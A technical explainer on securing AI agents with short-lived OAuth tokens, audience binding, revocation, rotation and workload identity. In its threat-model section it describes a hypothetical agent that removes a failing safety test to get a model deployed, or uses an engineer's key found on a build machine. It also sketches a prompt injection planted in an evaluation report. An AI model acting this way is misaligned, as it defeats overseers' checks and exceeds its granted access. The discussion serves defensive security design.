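# Short-lived tokens, audience binding and separation of duties for high-impact AI operations

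## Who acts, what a token contains, and which operations are high-impact

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on other systems, such as querying a database, changing a file, sending a message or starting a payment. To reach those systems, the agent presents a credential, as a person working on them by hand would. A credential is data that a service accepts as proof that the caller may do certain things. Anyone who obtains the credential, or who can influence the agent that holds it, can do some of what it allows.

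Security engineers limit that power in three ways. A short-lived token expires within minutes or hours of being issued. Audience binding restricts a token to one service. Separation of duties divides an operation so that no single agent or person can complete it. None of these methods began with AI. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the principles behind agent authorization as well established. It considers the setting new because the planner is probabilistic, discovers tools while it runs, and reads untrusted text as it makes decisions.

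The three limits matter most for high-impact operations, where a mistake or abuse would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse. Some are actions that AI agents take, such as deleting data or moving money. Others are actions on AI systems, such as copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), releasing a model, or changing its safety settings.

### The parties

Suppose that Ana, a release engineer at an AI company, asks the company's release agent to bring out a new version of a model. The agent reads the evaluation results, fetches the model from a registry (the company's store of trained models) and sends a deployment service a request to put the model into production, where customers will use it.

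Ana is the user. The operator is whoever configures the agent, chooses its model and tools, and sets its policy, in this case another team at Ana's company. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user from the operator because their authority can differ. A user may ask for something the operator's policy forbids, and an operator may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. For example, Ana might be allowed to read evaluations but not to deploy anything, even if the agent is able to do so.

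The remaining parties come from OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to someone's data or services. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out the problem it addresses. Before OAuth, a person who wanted one application to use her account at another had to hand over her password. The application stored it, gained far more access than it needed, and kept that access until she changed the password, which cut off every other application too. OAuth puts a separate credential, the access token, in the password's place, and distinguishes four roles:

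- the resource owner, who can grant access (in the example the company, which has given Ana some of its rights to exercise);
- the client, the application that makes the requests;
- the authorization server, which decides what a caller may have and issues tokens;
- the resource server, which holds the data or performs the operation, and checks the token.

The client first obtains the owner's authorization, usually through the authorization server. It then presents that authorization, along with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token. Finally, it sends the token with its request to the resource server, which validates the token and serves the request. The evaluation store, the registry and the deployment service are all resource servers, and one authorization server may issue tokens for all three.

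According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, an agent fits the client's role. The fit is imperfect. An ordinary application receives button clicks and completed forms, which make the user's intention fairly plain. An agent may receive a scanned invoice with a voice message, or a long email thread with an instruction at the top, and has to infer how much authority the user meant to give.

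### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. South treats authentication as a precondition for authorization, and notes that when an agent works for a person, the system must authenticate both the agent's software and the person. It must also record that the person wants to delegate particular permissions.

A service can be entirely certain that the release agent is calling and still have good reason to refuse. The error codes that Jones and Hardt (2012) define in the bearer-token part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* keep the two cases apart. If a token has expired, or is malformed or revoked, the service answers `invalid_token` with HTTP status 401, and the client may fetch a new token and try again. If the token is sound but the request needs greater privileges, the answer is `insufficient_scope`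 with status 403. (The web's own label for status 401 is "Unauthorized", which has not helped anyone to keep the terms straight.)

Agents add a third element, the model's decision to call a tool, which is easy to confuse with the other two. Surapani and colleagues insist that this decision authorizes nothing. The model proposes an action, and another component must decide whether to allow it. Their argument only needs to assume that language models are unreliable judges of their own permissions, not that they are malicious.

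### A decoded access token

An access token may be a meaningless string that the resource server uses to look up information, or it may contain that information along with a signature. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci) standardizes the second kind. A JSON Web Token has a header, a set of named fields called claims, and a signature, all encoded as text and joined by periods. Anyone who holds an unencrypted token can read it, but only someone with the authorization server's signing key can alter it without invalidating the signature.

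These are the claims of an illustrative token with which the release agent fetches the model:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
  "sub": "ana@lab.example",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
    "sub": "release-agent"
  },
  "client_id": "release-platform",
  "aud": "https://registry.lab.example",
  "scope": "models:read",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791364200,
  "jti": "7c1e5b0a94f2",
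  "cnf": {
    "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"
  }
}
```

The issuer claim, `iss`, identifies the authorization server that signed the token. The registry checks that this value exactly matches the issuer it trusts and verifies the signature with that issuer's key.

The subject, `sub`, is the party whose authority the call uses, and the actor, `act`, is the party making the call. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues introduced the actor claim in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* to express delegation, which they distinguish from impersonation. If the agent impersonated Ana, the token would contain only her identifier, and the registry could not tell the two apart. Delegation keeps the agent's identity separate and shows that it is acting for her. South reports that agents today often act indistinguishably from their users, so nobody can tell afterwards who did what.

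When no person is involved, such as in a nightly job that an agent runs on its own account, Bertocci has the token's subject identify the client application. If clients are allowed to choose their own identifiers, an attacker can register one that matches the subject identifier of a highly privileged user, and a carelessly written resource server will treat the two as the same.

The `client_id` field identifies the registered application that requested the token. It may not show which agent is acting, because a single registration may cover several agents, as *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out. That document, an individual's draft and not yet a standard, would also require an issuer inside the actor claim, as in the token above, because programs in different organizations could share the name "release-agent".

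The audience, `aud`, is the service the authorization server issued the token for. This token is for the registry, so the deployment service must reject it.

A token's scope defines the kinds of operation it permits. Each authorization server defines its own scope values, and no central list exists. These values tend to be coarse. For example, Surapani and colleagues point out that `email.send` does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. Similarly, `models:read` does not specify a model, a number of copies or a destination. Unless the registry applies finer rules, the token that lets the agent fetch one model for release also lets it fetch every other model in the store.

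`iat` and `exp` are times in seconds from the start of 1970. The authorization server issued this token at 09:00 UTC on October 7, 2026, and it expires ten minutes later. Bertocci's format requires an expiry time but sets no maximum lifetime. The sample token in his document lasts about 245 days, while one in the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues lasts 60 seconds.

The token identifier, `jti`, is unique to this token, so investigators can match an entry in the registry's log to the token's issuance. The last field, `cnf`, binds the token to a key. It contains a fingerprint of a public key, and the caller must sign its request to prove that it has the matching private key. This ties the token to its rightful holder but does not show that the request has a legitimate purpose, since a misbehaving agent can also sign.

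Bertocci's standard requires seven of these fields: issuer, subject, client, audience, issue time, expiry and token identifier. It does not require the actor or the bound key, so a compliant token can lack both.

### Bearer tokens and static API keys

Without the bound key, the token in the example would be a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt define as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. Because a copy works as well as the original, they advise against putting bearer tokens in web addresses, which servers are very likely to log.

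A static API key is also a bearer credential, but a cruder one, a long secret string that a service issues once and links to an account. Surapani and colleagues note that the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised machine that presents the same key.

| | Static API key | The token above |
|---|---|---|
| Identity behind the call | The account that owns the key | Ana as subject, the release agent as actor |
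| Where it works | Usually every service that accepts the account's keys | The registry |
| Permitted operations | Often everything the account may do | Reading models |
| End of validity | When someone revokes it by hand | 09:10 UTC the same day |
| A stolen copy | Works | Fails without the private key |

Static keys are still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures from an earlier publication showing that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. If those figures are roughly right, many companies could not tell which of their agents made a given call or on whose behalf. Switching from keys to tokens would not be enough to fix this, because a bearer token with a broad scope and a 245-day lifetime has most of the faults of an API key.

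### Which operations are high-impact

Surapani and colleagues argue that every call an agent makes to an outside system, even a harmless read, needs an authorization decision. Few calls justify the delay and expense of the strictest controls. Three properties help identify the ones that do: impact, the harm done if the operation goes wrong; likelihood, the chance that it goes wrong; and reversibility, how fully and quickly someone can restore the earlier state.

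High-impact operations are often reversible only in part or under certain conditions. A company can restore a deleted database if it has a recent backup that the same credential could not also delete. It may recover a mistaken payment with the help of the recipient's bank. It cannot recall model weights once a copy has left its control. It can withdraw a faulty model release within minutes, but this does not undo the answers the model has already given customers or the actions it has taken in their systems. Altered safety settings take only a moment to change back, but the harm continues until somebody notices, so the speed of detection matters more than the speed of repair.

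A rough calculation shows how the properties combine. Let *n* be the number of times an operation runs in a year, *p* the share of runs that go wrong, and *c* the average cost of a failure after all possible repair. The expected yearly loss is *n* × *p* × *c*. With invented figures:

- An agent deletes temporary files 50,000 times a year, errs once in 10,000 runs, and each error costs $200. The expected loss is $1,000.
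- The release agent deploys models 100 times a year, one deployment in 500 goes wrong, and a bad one costs $500,000. The expected loss is $100,000.
- Staff copy weights to an outside partner four times a year, one copy in 1,000 reaches the wrong hands, and the cost is $500 million. The expected loss is $2 million.

The least reliable number in each line is *p*, the likelihood of failure. A company can estimate it for accidents from past errors, but an attacker chooses when to act, and a hijacked agent can raise the chance of failure on its next call from one in a thousand to near certainty. A low estimate of likelihood is therefore a poor reason to take an operation off the list. Impact and reversibility should determine whether an operation counts as high-impact, and likelihood can help decide which ones to protect first.

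By this test, reading evaluation results is routine and deploying a model to customers is high-impact. Whether fetching the model is high-impact depends on where the copy goes. Copying it to the company's own production machines is routine, but copying it to an outside address may be the worst thing the agent could do. Surapani and colleagues include this combination of permitted reading and then permitted sending in their threat model, and a service that judges each call separately can easily miss it.

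### Five ways an operation goes wrong

A thief may steal the agent's token from a log or a compromised machine and use it to call the registry from somewhere else. In the other four kinds of failure, the service usually receives a genuine, unexpired token from its rightful holder, and every check on the token's fields passes.

Instructions planted in the agent's input may hijack it, an attack usually called prompt injection. For example, someone outside the company gets a sentence into an evaluation report telling the reader to release a different model. The agent has to read the report, and it treats the sentence as an order. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which the agent uses Ana's authority to follow instructions that have none. Security researchers have long called the general case the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its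 authority for someone who lacks it.

An agent can also pursue its assigned task in an unauthorized way without an attacker being involved. Suppose the deployment service rejects a new model because it failed one safety evaluation. The agent has permission to manage evaluation runs, so it removes the failing test, runs the rest and resubmits the model. If it instead uses an engineer's key found on the build machine, the failure overlaps with theft. The threat model in the review by Surapani and colleagues lists careless users, hostile content and compromised sub-agents, but has no separate category for an agent that takes unauthorized steps to complete its task. This case should have its own category because there is no intruder to keep out.

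A malicious insider starts with legitimate access. An engineer may copy the weights himself, or he may quietly widen the release agent's permissions and have the agent copy them, so that the agent's name appears in the log for the copying.

Finally, people and agents make honest mistakes. If Ana types the wrong version number, or the agent confuses two builds with similar names, they can release a model to customers before testing is finished, even though the token is valid and the records are in order.

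## Token lifetime: what expiry limits and what it does not

If the release agent's token were a bearer token, a stolen copy would stop working at 09:10 even if nobody noticed the theft. The protection this gives depends on how quickly the thief acts, and even more on whether he can get another token when the stolen one expires.

### Checking the time

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines the expiry field, `exp`, as the time from which a service must no longer accept a token. The registry refuses a call once its own clock reaches `exp`, so if `exp` is 09:10:00, it refuses a request that arrives at exactly 09:10:00.

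Clocks on different machines disagree slightly, so Jones lets services add some leeway, usually a few minutes at most. One Rust library for checking tokens adds 60 seconds by default, according to its code, which the database company Materialize hosts in its developer documentation. An extra minute hardly matters for a one-hour token, but it doubles the life of a one-minute token. If the registry's clock runs slow, the token's life is extended further by the amount the clock lags.

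The registry usually checks the token only when a request arrives. If the agent starts a two-hour download of model weights at 09:09:59, the download will normally run to the end. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) summarizes an essay by Michał Piszczek that gives similar cases, in which an open connection goes on carrying commands and a background worker finishes an export that someone started with a valid token. Agents create more such cases. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Expiry stops new requests, but a service must check the token again during the work if expiry is to stop operations already under way.

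A gateway in front of the registry may cache the result of a token check so that it doesn't have to repeat it. If it keeps that result for five minutes and the token expires after one, the gateway will accept the expired token for another four minutes. The cached result has to expire no later than the token does.

### Asking the issuer

A token's signature can still be valid when the authorization server would no longer issue the token. If the company disables Ana's account at 09:02, a registry that checks only the signature and the fields will keep serving her agent until 09:10.

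The registry can instead check a token with the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized this exchange. The registry sends the server the token and its own credentials, and receives a short document whose `active` field is either true or false. The credentials are needed because an attacker could otherwise submit random strings until one came back active. Before returning "true", the server must make every check that applies to the token: that it has not expired, its period of validity has begun, it has not been revoked, its signature is valid, and it may be used at the service making the request. A "false" should come without a reason, to avoid revealing the server's internal state.

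A lookup on every call gives the registry current information, but it adds a network trip each time and makes the registry completely dependent on the issuer. AARC, a community that works on access to research systems, warns in its slides on token lifetimes that problems at the issuer can cut off access to everything that relies on it. Services that check signatures locally depend less on the issuer, but they still have to fetch its signing keys from time to time.

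Many services compromise by caching the answer. Richer allows this as long as no service keeps an answer after the token expires, but he notes that a revoked token can then keep working for a time. He suggests turning the cache off for very sensitive services.

### Revoking a token early

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that a client can send to ask the authorization server to invalidate a token. Servers must support this request for refresh tokens (the longer-lived credentials a client uses to get new access tokens), but the standard only recommends support for access tokens. Without that support, access tokens already issued remain valid after the refresh token they came from is revoked.

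The reply to a revocation request is also easy to misread, because the authorization server returns HTTP status 200 whether it has revoked the token or the token was never valid. Some servers may learn of the revocation later than others. A client can revoke only its own tokens, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that the specification is not meant as a defense against theft. A security team that has just found malware on Ana's laptop needs a broader mechanism. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft, would let an incident-management tool or an outside identity provider ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once.

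None of this affects a registry that never checks a token's current status, unless another system notifies it. According to Lane, the OpenID Shared Signals Framework standardizes the format of such notifications and how organizations exchange them. When the company decides that Ana's laptop is compromised, its identity system sends a signed message to every subscribed service, and each service can then refuse her tokens. Lane reports that a German plan for digital infrastructure across the country's 16 states adopts this framework, but that its designers will review the choice based on how mature the implementations are. He considers the plan's promise of fast propagation unproven in practice.

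Suppose the company revokes the ten-minute token two minutes after issuing it:

| How the registry checks | Longest time the revoked token works | If the authorization server is down |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and fields only | 8 minutes, plus leeway | Existing tokens work until they expire |
| Lookup on every call | Any delay inside the authorization server | Every call fails |
| Lookup with a one-minute cache | 1 minute, plus any such delay | Calls fail as cached answers run out |
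| Signature and fields, plus pushed messages | Delivery time, or 8 minutes plus leeway if the message is lost | Existing tokens work until they expire |

Piszczek proposes measuring the delay directly as "revocation completion time", which runs from the decision to revoke until the last service, region or queue covered by the policy stops accepting the token. To measure it, a team revokes a test credential and keeps sending requests by every route until each one fails. His example target is under five seconds for 99% of revocations that affect privileged writes. He multiplies the delay by the rate of action because an agent can act much faster than a person. At 100 accepted actions a second, a 15-minute token allows 90,000 actions. A single agent that waits for a language model between calls will not reach that rate, but a large group of agents sharing a credential could.

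In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) concede that services that check tokens locally cannot always revoke them everywhere immediately. They recommend short lifetimes partly for this reason, since a token expires even if the revocation message arrives late or never arrives.

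### Deriving the exposure window

Let *L* be the token's lifetime, *a* its age when it leaks, and *t* the time between the leak and the thief's first attempt to use it. The attempt succeeds if *a* + *t* is less than *L*, in other words if the token was younger than *L* − *t* when it leaked. If the leak is equally likely at every moment of the token's life, the share of moments that satisfy this is (*L* − *t*) / *L*. The chance that the stolen token still works is therefore

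**1 − *t*/*L*** when *t* is less than *L*, and zero otherwise.

A token that does work has, on average, half of *L* − *t* left to run. Multiplying that by the chance of success gives the average time for which a thief can use a stolen token, counting failures as zero: (*L* − *t*)² / 2*L*. For a thief who needs five minutes to make his first call:

| Lifetime | Chance that the token works | Average usable time |
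|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 92% | 25 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 3.3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0% | None |

Cutting the token lifetime from an hour to 15 minutes reduces the average time the thief has to do damage by a factor of more than seven, but still leaves him with a two-in-three chance of success.

If someone finds the token years later in an old log or backup, the formula gives a probability of zero for all three lifetimes. A static API key has no expiry, which is equivalent to letting *L* grow without limit, so the probability approaches 1.

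The result rests on several assumptions, and real systems break most of them in ways that help the thief. One assumption is that leaks happen at random times in a token's life. An agent that writes its token to a log on the first call gives the thief almost the whole lifetime to use it. Many clients also renew tokens early to avoid using an expired one. If the release agent renews its 15-minute tokens halfway through their life, a thief who copies the current one has at least seven and a half minutes left, so the thief who needs five minutes succeeds every time.

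The formula also assumes exact clocks. With 60 seconds of leeway, the five-minute token in the table works in one case in five. The formula leaves out revocation and holder binding, either of which would help the defender. It also assumes the thief has only one token and cannot use it to get anything that lasts longer.

### Secrets with no expiry date

The formula's extreme case is common in practice. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts about 28.6 million new secrets, such as API keys and passwords, that developers put into public code on GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian also retests secrets it found in earlier years. Of those that worked when it found them in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026, as did 66% of those from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025.

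A year earlier, GitGuardian had tested the same secrets from 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked. Fewer than one in ten of those stopped working over the following year. The company says this is because teams have copied each key into build systems, container images and several code repositories, and would rather leave it alone than risk breaking something.

GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its percentages cover only secrets it could confirm by testing, which can be a small part of what it finds. For example, it found 24,008 distinct secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools and data, and could confirm that 2,117 worked. By its own risk models, about 10% of working secrets are low-impact because they open a test environment or an account with few rights. But even if the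 true survival rate were half of what GitGuardian reports, about a third of the keys that leaked in 2022 would still work, whereas an access token with a one-hour lifetime would have expired within an hour of being issued.

### The cost of short lifetimes

An agent whose token expires needs a new one to keep working. If a company has 30,000 agents and each holds a separate token for each of four services, 120,000 tokens are in use at any time. The authorization server must issue about 33 tokens a second if tokens last one hour, and 400 a second if they last five minutes. Both rates double if agents renew their tokens halfway through their lifetimes.

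A modern server can easily sign 400 tokens a second. With introspection, the authorization server would have to answer 30,000 queries a second if each agent made one call a second. Short-lived tokens that services check locally put much less load on the server, but a revoked token can keep working for a few minutes.

The larger problem arises when the issuer fails. If it is down for ten minutes, every agent using five-minute tokens stops before service returns. With one-hour tokens that agents renew at the last moment, one token in six expires during the outage. An agent that needs all four of its tokens then has a 52% chance of losing at least one (1 − (5/6)⁴, if the tokens expire independently of each other). If agents renew at the halfway point instead, each token has at least half an hour left when the outage starts, so no agent stops, but a stolen token also stays valid for longer on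 average. The issuer also faces a surge of requests when it comes back. If all 120,000 arrive within a minute, it has to handle 2,000 a second, five times its normal load with five-minute tokens.

Published advice on token lifetimes reflects the difficulty of choosing one number. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a maximum of one hour for access tokens, with shorter periods for riskier resources, and ask cloud providers to let customers set the lifetime. Their document is a draft for US federal agencies, and public comments on it closed in January 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends short-lived tokens because attackers can steal them from a client's storage or a server's caches and logs, but it gives no figure.

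One hour is a sensible maximum token lifetime for the release agent's routine reads. A five-minute limit for model deployment would cause the company little inconvenience, because the agent deploys about twice a week and can request a token when it needs one. The load calculation only matters for tokens that agents hold all the time.

### Attackers at machine speed

Expiry may seem pointless if software can find and use a stolen credential in seconds. There is real evidence that attacks have become this fast, although much of it comes from GitGuardian. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, which presents GitGuardian's case, describes an intrusion in which an AI agent using the ARTEX attack framework began taking data from a company's vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. In a test by GitGuardian's researchers, an agent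 using the same framework began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds of starting. It found eight of the nine credentials the researchers had planted, including one that a developer had supposedly deleted in the next revision of the code, but the model declined to use them.

With *t* at ten seconds, the formula gives the thief a 99.7% chance of making a first call before a one-hour token expires, and a 96.7% chance with a five-minute token. Expiry is therefore unlikely to stop the first call, but it does limit later ones. The average usable time is about 30 minutes for the one-hour token and a little over two minutes for the five-minute token.

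The timings also start too late for this purpose, because they run from the beginning of the search, whereas *t* runs from the leak. A credential may have been in public code for three years before an agent begins its six-second search. Faster search makes old secrets that still work more dangerous, since an agent can search years of old revisions as easily as this morning's, but it doesn't help a thief who finds tokens that expired in 2023. The objection is reasonable for tokens that leak into a place an attacker is already watching, such as a log on a compromised server, where both times are short.

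Two minutes can still be enough to do harm, because one call can send money or start a copy of the weights. A thief can also use the token to create access that outlasts it. The article advises anyone replacing a leaked credential to look for new keys, new accounts and new role assignments, and Lane adds scheduled exports and links that give access without a login. If a five-minute token can create a permanent API key, a competent attacker can use it to get a key that still works after the token expires. Companies should therefore not let ordinary agent tokens create credentials or grant roles, however short-lived the tokens are.

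Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest single-use tokens for high-risk applications. A stolen copy is useless once the agent has used the original, but it still works if the thief uses it first. The service has to store each used token's identifier until the token expires, so a shorter lifetime means fewer identifiers to store.

### A thief who stays

A thief is much harder to deal with if he has code running inside the agent's runtime, the environment in which its software executes, than if he has only a copy of one token. When the release agent's token expires at 09:10, the agent requests another, and the thief receives that one too. Holder binding does not keep him out either because, as Lane explains, malicious code in the client can have the client sign for it without stealing the private key.

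An attacker who can keep renewing an agent's tokens has access until someone notices him and the authorization server stops issuing tokens to that agent, and then until the last token expires. Shortening the token lifetime *L* reduces only that final period, so it has little effect on his total exposure window. Shorter lifetimes also give the company a practical way to shut the agent out, because it only has to refuse the next renewal at one authorization server and does not need to reach every service the agent uses. Galluzzo and Regenscheid make the same point about refresh tokens, which let a provider stop issuing new access tokens without having to make every access token revocable.

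If the company takes six hours to find the intruder and then cuts off renewal immediately, the intruder has access for up to seven hours with one-hour tokens, or up to six hours and five minutes with five-minute tokens. Finding the intruder in one hour instead of six would shorten that access by five hours with either token lifetime.

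## Rotation, and replacing the stored secret

The release agent has to prove its identity each time it asks the authorization server for a token. If it uses a password that never expires, a thief who copies the password can request tokens until the company replaces it. Short-lived tokens don't help here, because the thief can request a new one whenever the old one expires.

*Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from the identity software maker WSO2, shows how to connect an agent to Anthropic's Claude models with a short-lived token instead of a static API key. To get that token, however, the agent logs in to WSO2's identity server with an agent ID and a secret. This is an improvement, because the secret goes only to that server, which can log its use and refuse it. But a leaked agent secret could do more harm than a leaked Claude key, because it gives access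 to every service for which the server will issue the agent a token, not only to Claude.

A company can replace an agent's long-lived credential each time the agent uses it. Alternatively, the platform that runs the agent can identify it, so the agent needs no secret. If an outside service requires a permanent key, the company can at least keep the key away from the agent.

### Rotating refresh tokens

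Suppose Ana logs in once and approves the release agent's access. The authorization server gives the agent a one-hour access token and a refresh token, R1. Watson (2026), in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, notes that OAuth 2.0 doesn't specify when refresh tokens expire and calls them only "typically long-lasting", although many servers now shorten their lifetimes. Without rotation, the agent or anyone who had copied R1 could use it every hour for months to get a new access token.

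With rotation, each refresh token works once:

1. The agent presents R1. The server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. It marks R1 as used and records that R2 replaced it.
2. An hour later the agent presents R2 and receives R3, and so on. All the refresh tokens that descend from Ana's login form a family.
3. If someone presents a token that the server has marked as used, the server treats this as a sign that two parties hold it. It revokes the whole family, including the newest token.
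4. Ana logs in again, which starts a new family.

The server revokes the whole family because a reused token could come from either the agent or the thief. If the thief copies R2 and uses it before the agent does, he receives R3, and the agent then looks like the intruder when it presents R2. Refusing only that request would lock out the agent and leave the thief with a working token.

The thief keeps his access until the agent next renews, and then until his last access token expires. If the agent renews every hour, he has access for about two hours at most. But the release agent deploys only about twice a week. If it renews only when it has work to do, a thief who copies its refresh token on Monday may go unnoticed until Thursday.

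A thief can avoid detection by waiting until the company has retired the agent and then using its last refresh token, which nobody else will ever present. To prevent this, the company should revoke an agent's refresh token when it retires the agent, and end any token family that has gone unused for, say, a week. Rotation also does not stop malicious code inside the agent's runtime from taking each access token as it arrives, without using the refresh token.

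A legitimate agent can trigger the same alarm. Suppose it sends R2, the server marks R2 as used and replies with R3, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. When the agent tries again with R2, the server revokes the family. The same happens when two copies of an agent share a refresh token and try to renew it at the same moment. These failures are rare for one agent, but in a company where 30,000 agents renew every hour and one reply in 100,000 goes missing, about seven agents a day lose access until a person logs in again.

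Giving each copy of the agent its own family removes the collisions between copies. To handle lost replies, some servers accept a used token again for a short grace period, such as 30 seconds. If the server sends R3 again during that period, a thief who used R2 now holds the same token as the agent, and their next renewals will collide and trigger reuse detection. If the server issues a different token each time, the thief and the agent can renew separately from then on, and the server will never detect the theft.

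*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, applies its rotation rule only to public clients. These are programs that cannot keep a secret, such as an app on a laptop whose owner can read all its files. As WorkOS, an identity vendor, summarizes the rule, a public client's refresh tokens must either rotate or be sender-constrained, which means tied to a key that the client holds. Other clients must authenticate themselves when they renew, so a stolen refresh token is not enough on its own, though their means of authenticating may be another stored secret. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2025) keep the rule in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft that would replace the 2012 standard. The responsible working group plans to submit the draft for approval in December 2026.

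Holder binding suits the release agent better than rotation. The agent runs on a company server that can protect a private key, and with holder binding it can safely retry after a lost reply. Rotation makes more sense for software on people's own devices, where a locked-out user only has to log in again.

### Rotating signing keys

The authorization server also has a long-lived secret, the private key it uses to sign tokens. Resource servers verify the signatures with the matching public key, which they fetch from a list the authorization server publishes. Each key on the list has an identifier, `kid`, and each token includes the `kid` of the key used to sign it.

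Changing the key takes several steps because services keep copies of the list and tokens signed with the old key remain in use. Suppose services keep the list for up to 24 hours, the longest-lived token (for a nightly evaluation job) lasts 12 hours, and services allow five minutes of leeway for clocks. To replace key A with key B, the company could follow this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Reason for the timing |
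|---|---|---|
| Monday, October 12, 2026, 09:00 | The server publishes B next to A and keeps signing with A | Services need time to fetch B |
| Tuesday, October 13, 09:00 | The server starts signing with B | Every copy of the old list has expired |
| Tuesday, October 13, 21:00 | The last token signed with A expires | The server issued it just before 09:00 |
| Tuesday, October 13, 21:05 | The server removes A from the list | The clock leeway has passed |
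| Wednesday, October 14, 21:05 | The last stored copy of A expires | A service may have fetched the list just before the removal |

If the server switched to B as soon as it published B, a registry with Sunday night's list would reject new tokens for most of Monday. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes how the company reduces this risk when it verifies tokens that its customers' systems sign. OpenAI keeps a customer's list of keys for 600 seconds, and if a token names a key that is not on the list, OpenAI fetches the list again before rejecting the token. Customers who upload their keys by hand have to upload a new key before they start signing with it, because OpenAI cannot fetch their lists.

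The longest token lifetime determines how long the old key has to stay on the list. If, just before the switch, the server had issued even one token that lasted 245 days, like the sample in Bertocci's standard, the company would have to keep publishing A until mid-June 2027 or break that token.

If someone steals private key A, the company has to remove key A from the list immediately, even though every token signed with it will then fail. Keeping the overlap would give the thief another 12 hours or more to use forged tokens, which he can write for any user, service and expiry time. Even after the removal, a service will accept forged tokens until its copy of the list expires, so one that stores the list for a day stays exposed for up to a day. Fetching the list again when a key is missing doesn't help, because the forged tokens refer to a key that the service already has.

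### Identity based on evidence

The agent doesn't need its own secret if the company can identify it another way. The system that runs a program already records which machine it started the program on, from which files and under which account. Workload identity uses this information to give the program a signed identity document.

SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for such documents, and SPIRE is software that issues them. Suppose the release agent runs in a container (a program packaged with everything it needs) under Kubernetes, a common system for running containers. It gets its identity as follows:

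1. When the machine starts, a SPIRE helper program on it sends the SPIRE server evidence of where it is running. On a Google Cloud virtual machine, this can be a token in which Google identifies the machine, a method that Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* calls the production-grade option.
2. The SPIRE server verifies Google's signature and accepts the helper.
3. The release agent asks the helper for an identity document, without presenting a password. The helper finds out from the operating system and Kubernetes which process is calling, which container image it came from and which service account it runs under. (A service account is an account for a program.)
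4. If these facts match an entry that an administrator has registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived document with a name such as `spiffe://lab.example/release-agent`. The document is either a certificate or a JSON Web Token, and the helper replaces it before it expires.

SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", which has nothing to do with AI.

Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a ready-made version for AI agents. Google gives each agent a SPIFFE name and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. It binds the agent's access tokens for Google's services to that certificate. The name comes from the resource that hosts the agent. If the company deletes the release agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent gets a new name and has no permissions until someone grants them. The grants to the old name become inactive but stay in the company's policies until someone removes them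 by hand.

The document is good evidence that a particular program is calling from a known place. But as Otsuka and colleagues explain, workload identity authenticates the container and doesn't guarantee what the process inside it will do next. The same model can respond differently to the same input, and an attacker can inject instructions into an agent's prompt without changing the program. The container image may not determine which model the agent uses, because many agents call a model over the network. Workload identity therefore helps protect against stolen credentials, but not against a hijacked agent.

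If the registered entry checks only the service account, an engineer who can start his own container under that account will receive the release agent's identity. The administrator can prevent this by adding a fingerprint of the approved container image to the entry, but must then update the entry whenever the agent's software changes.

### Exchanging the document for a provider's token

An outside service has no reason to trust the company's identity documents without a prior agreement. The usual arrangement is workload identity federation, in which the service accepts a document from an issuer it trusts and returns its own short-lived token. Cloud companies offered this before AI providers did. Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation*, for example, follows the OAuth token exchange standard and accepts credentials from GitHub, Kubernetes clusters, and Amazon's and Microsoft's identity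 systems.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* has the customer set up three records. An issuer record identifies the system whose signatures Anthropic should trust, such as the company's production cluster. A service account is the agent's identity at Anthropic. A rule connects the two, for example by letting the release agent act as that service account if it presents a document from the production cluster that names it. The agent sends its document and specifies the rule. Anthropic checks the signature and the rule's conditions, then returns an access token. When the token is about to expire, the agent's software repeats the exchange, so there is no refresh token to rotate or steal.

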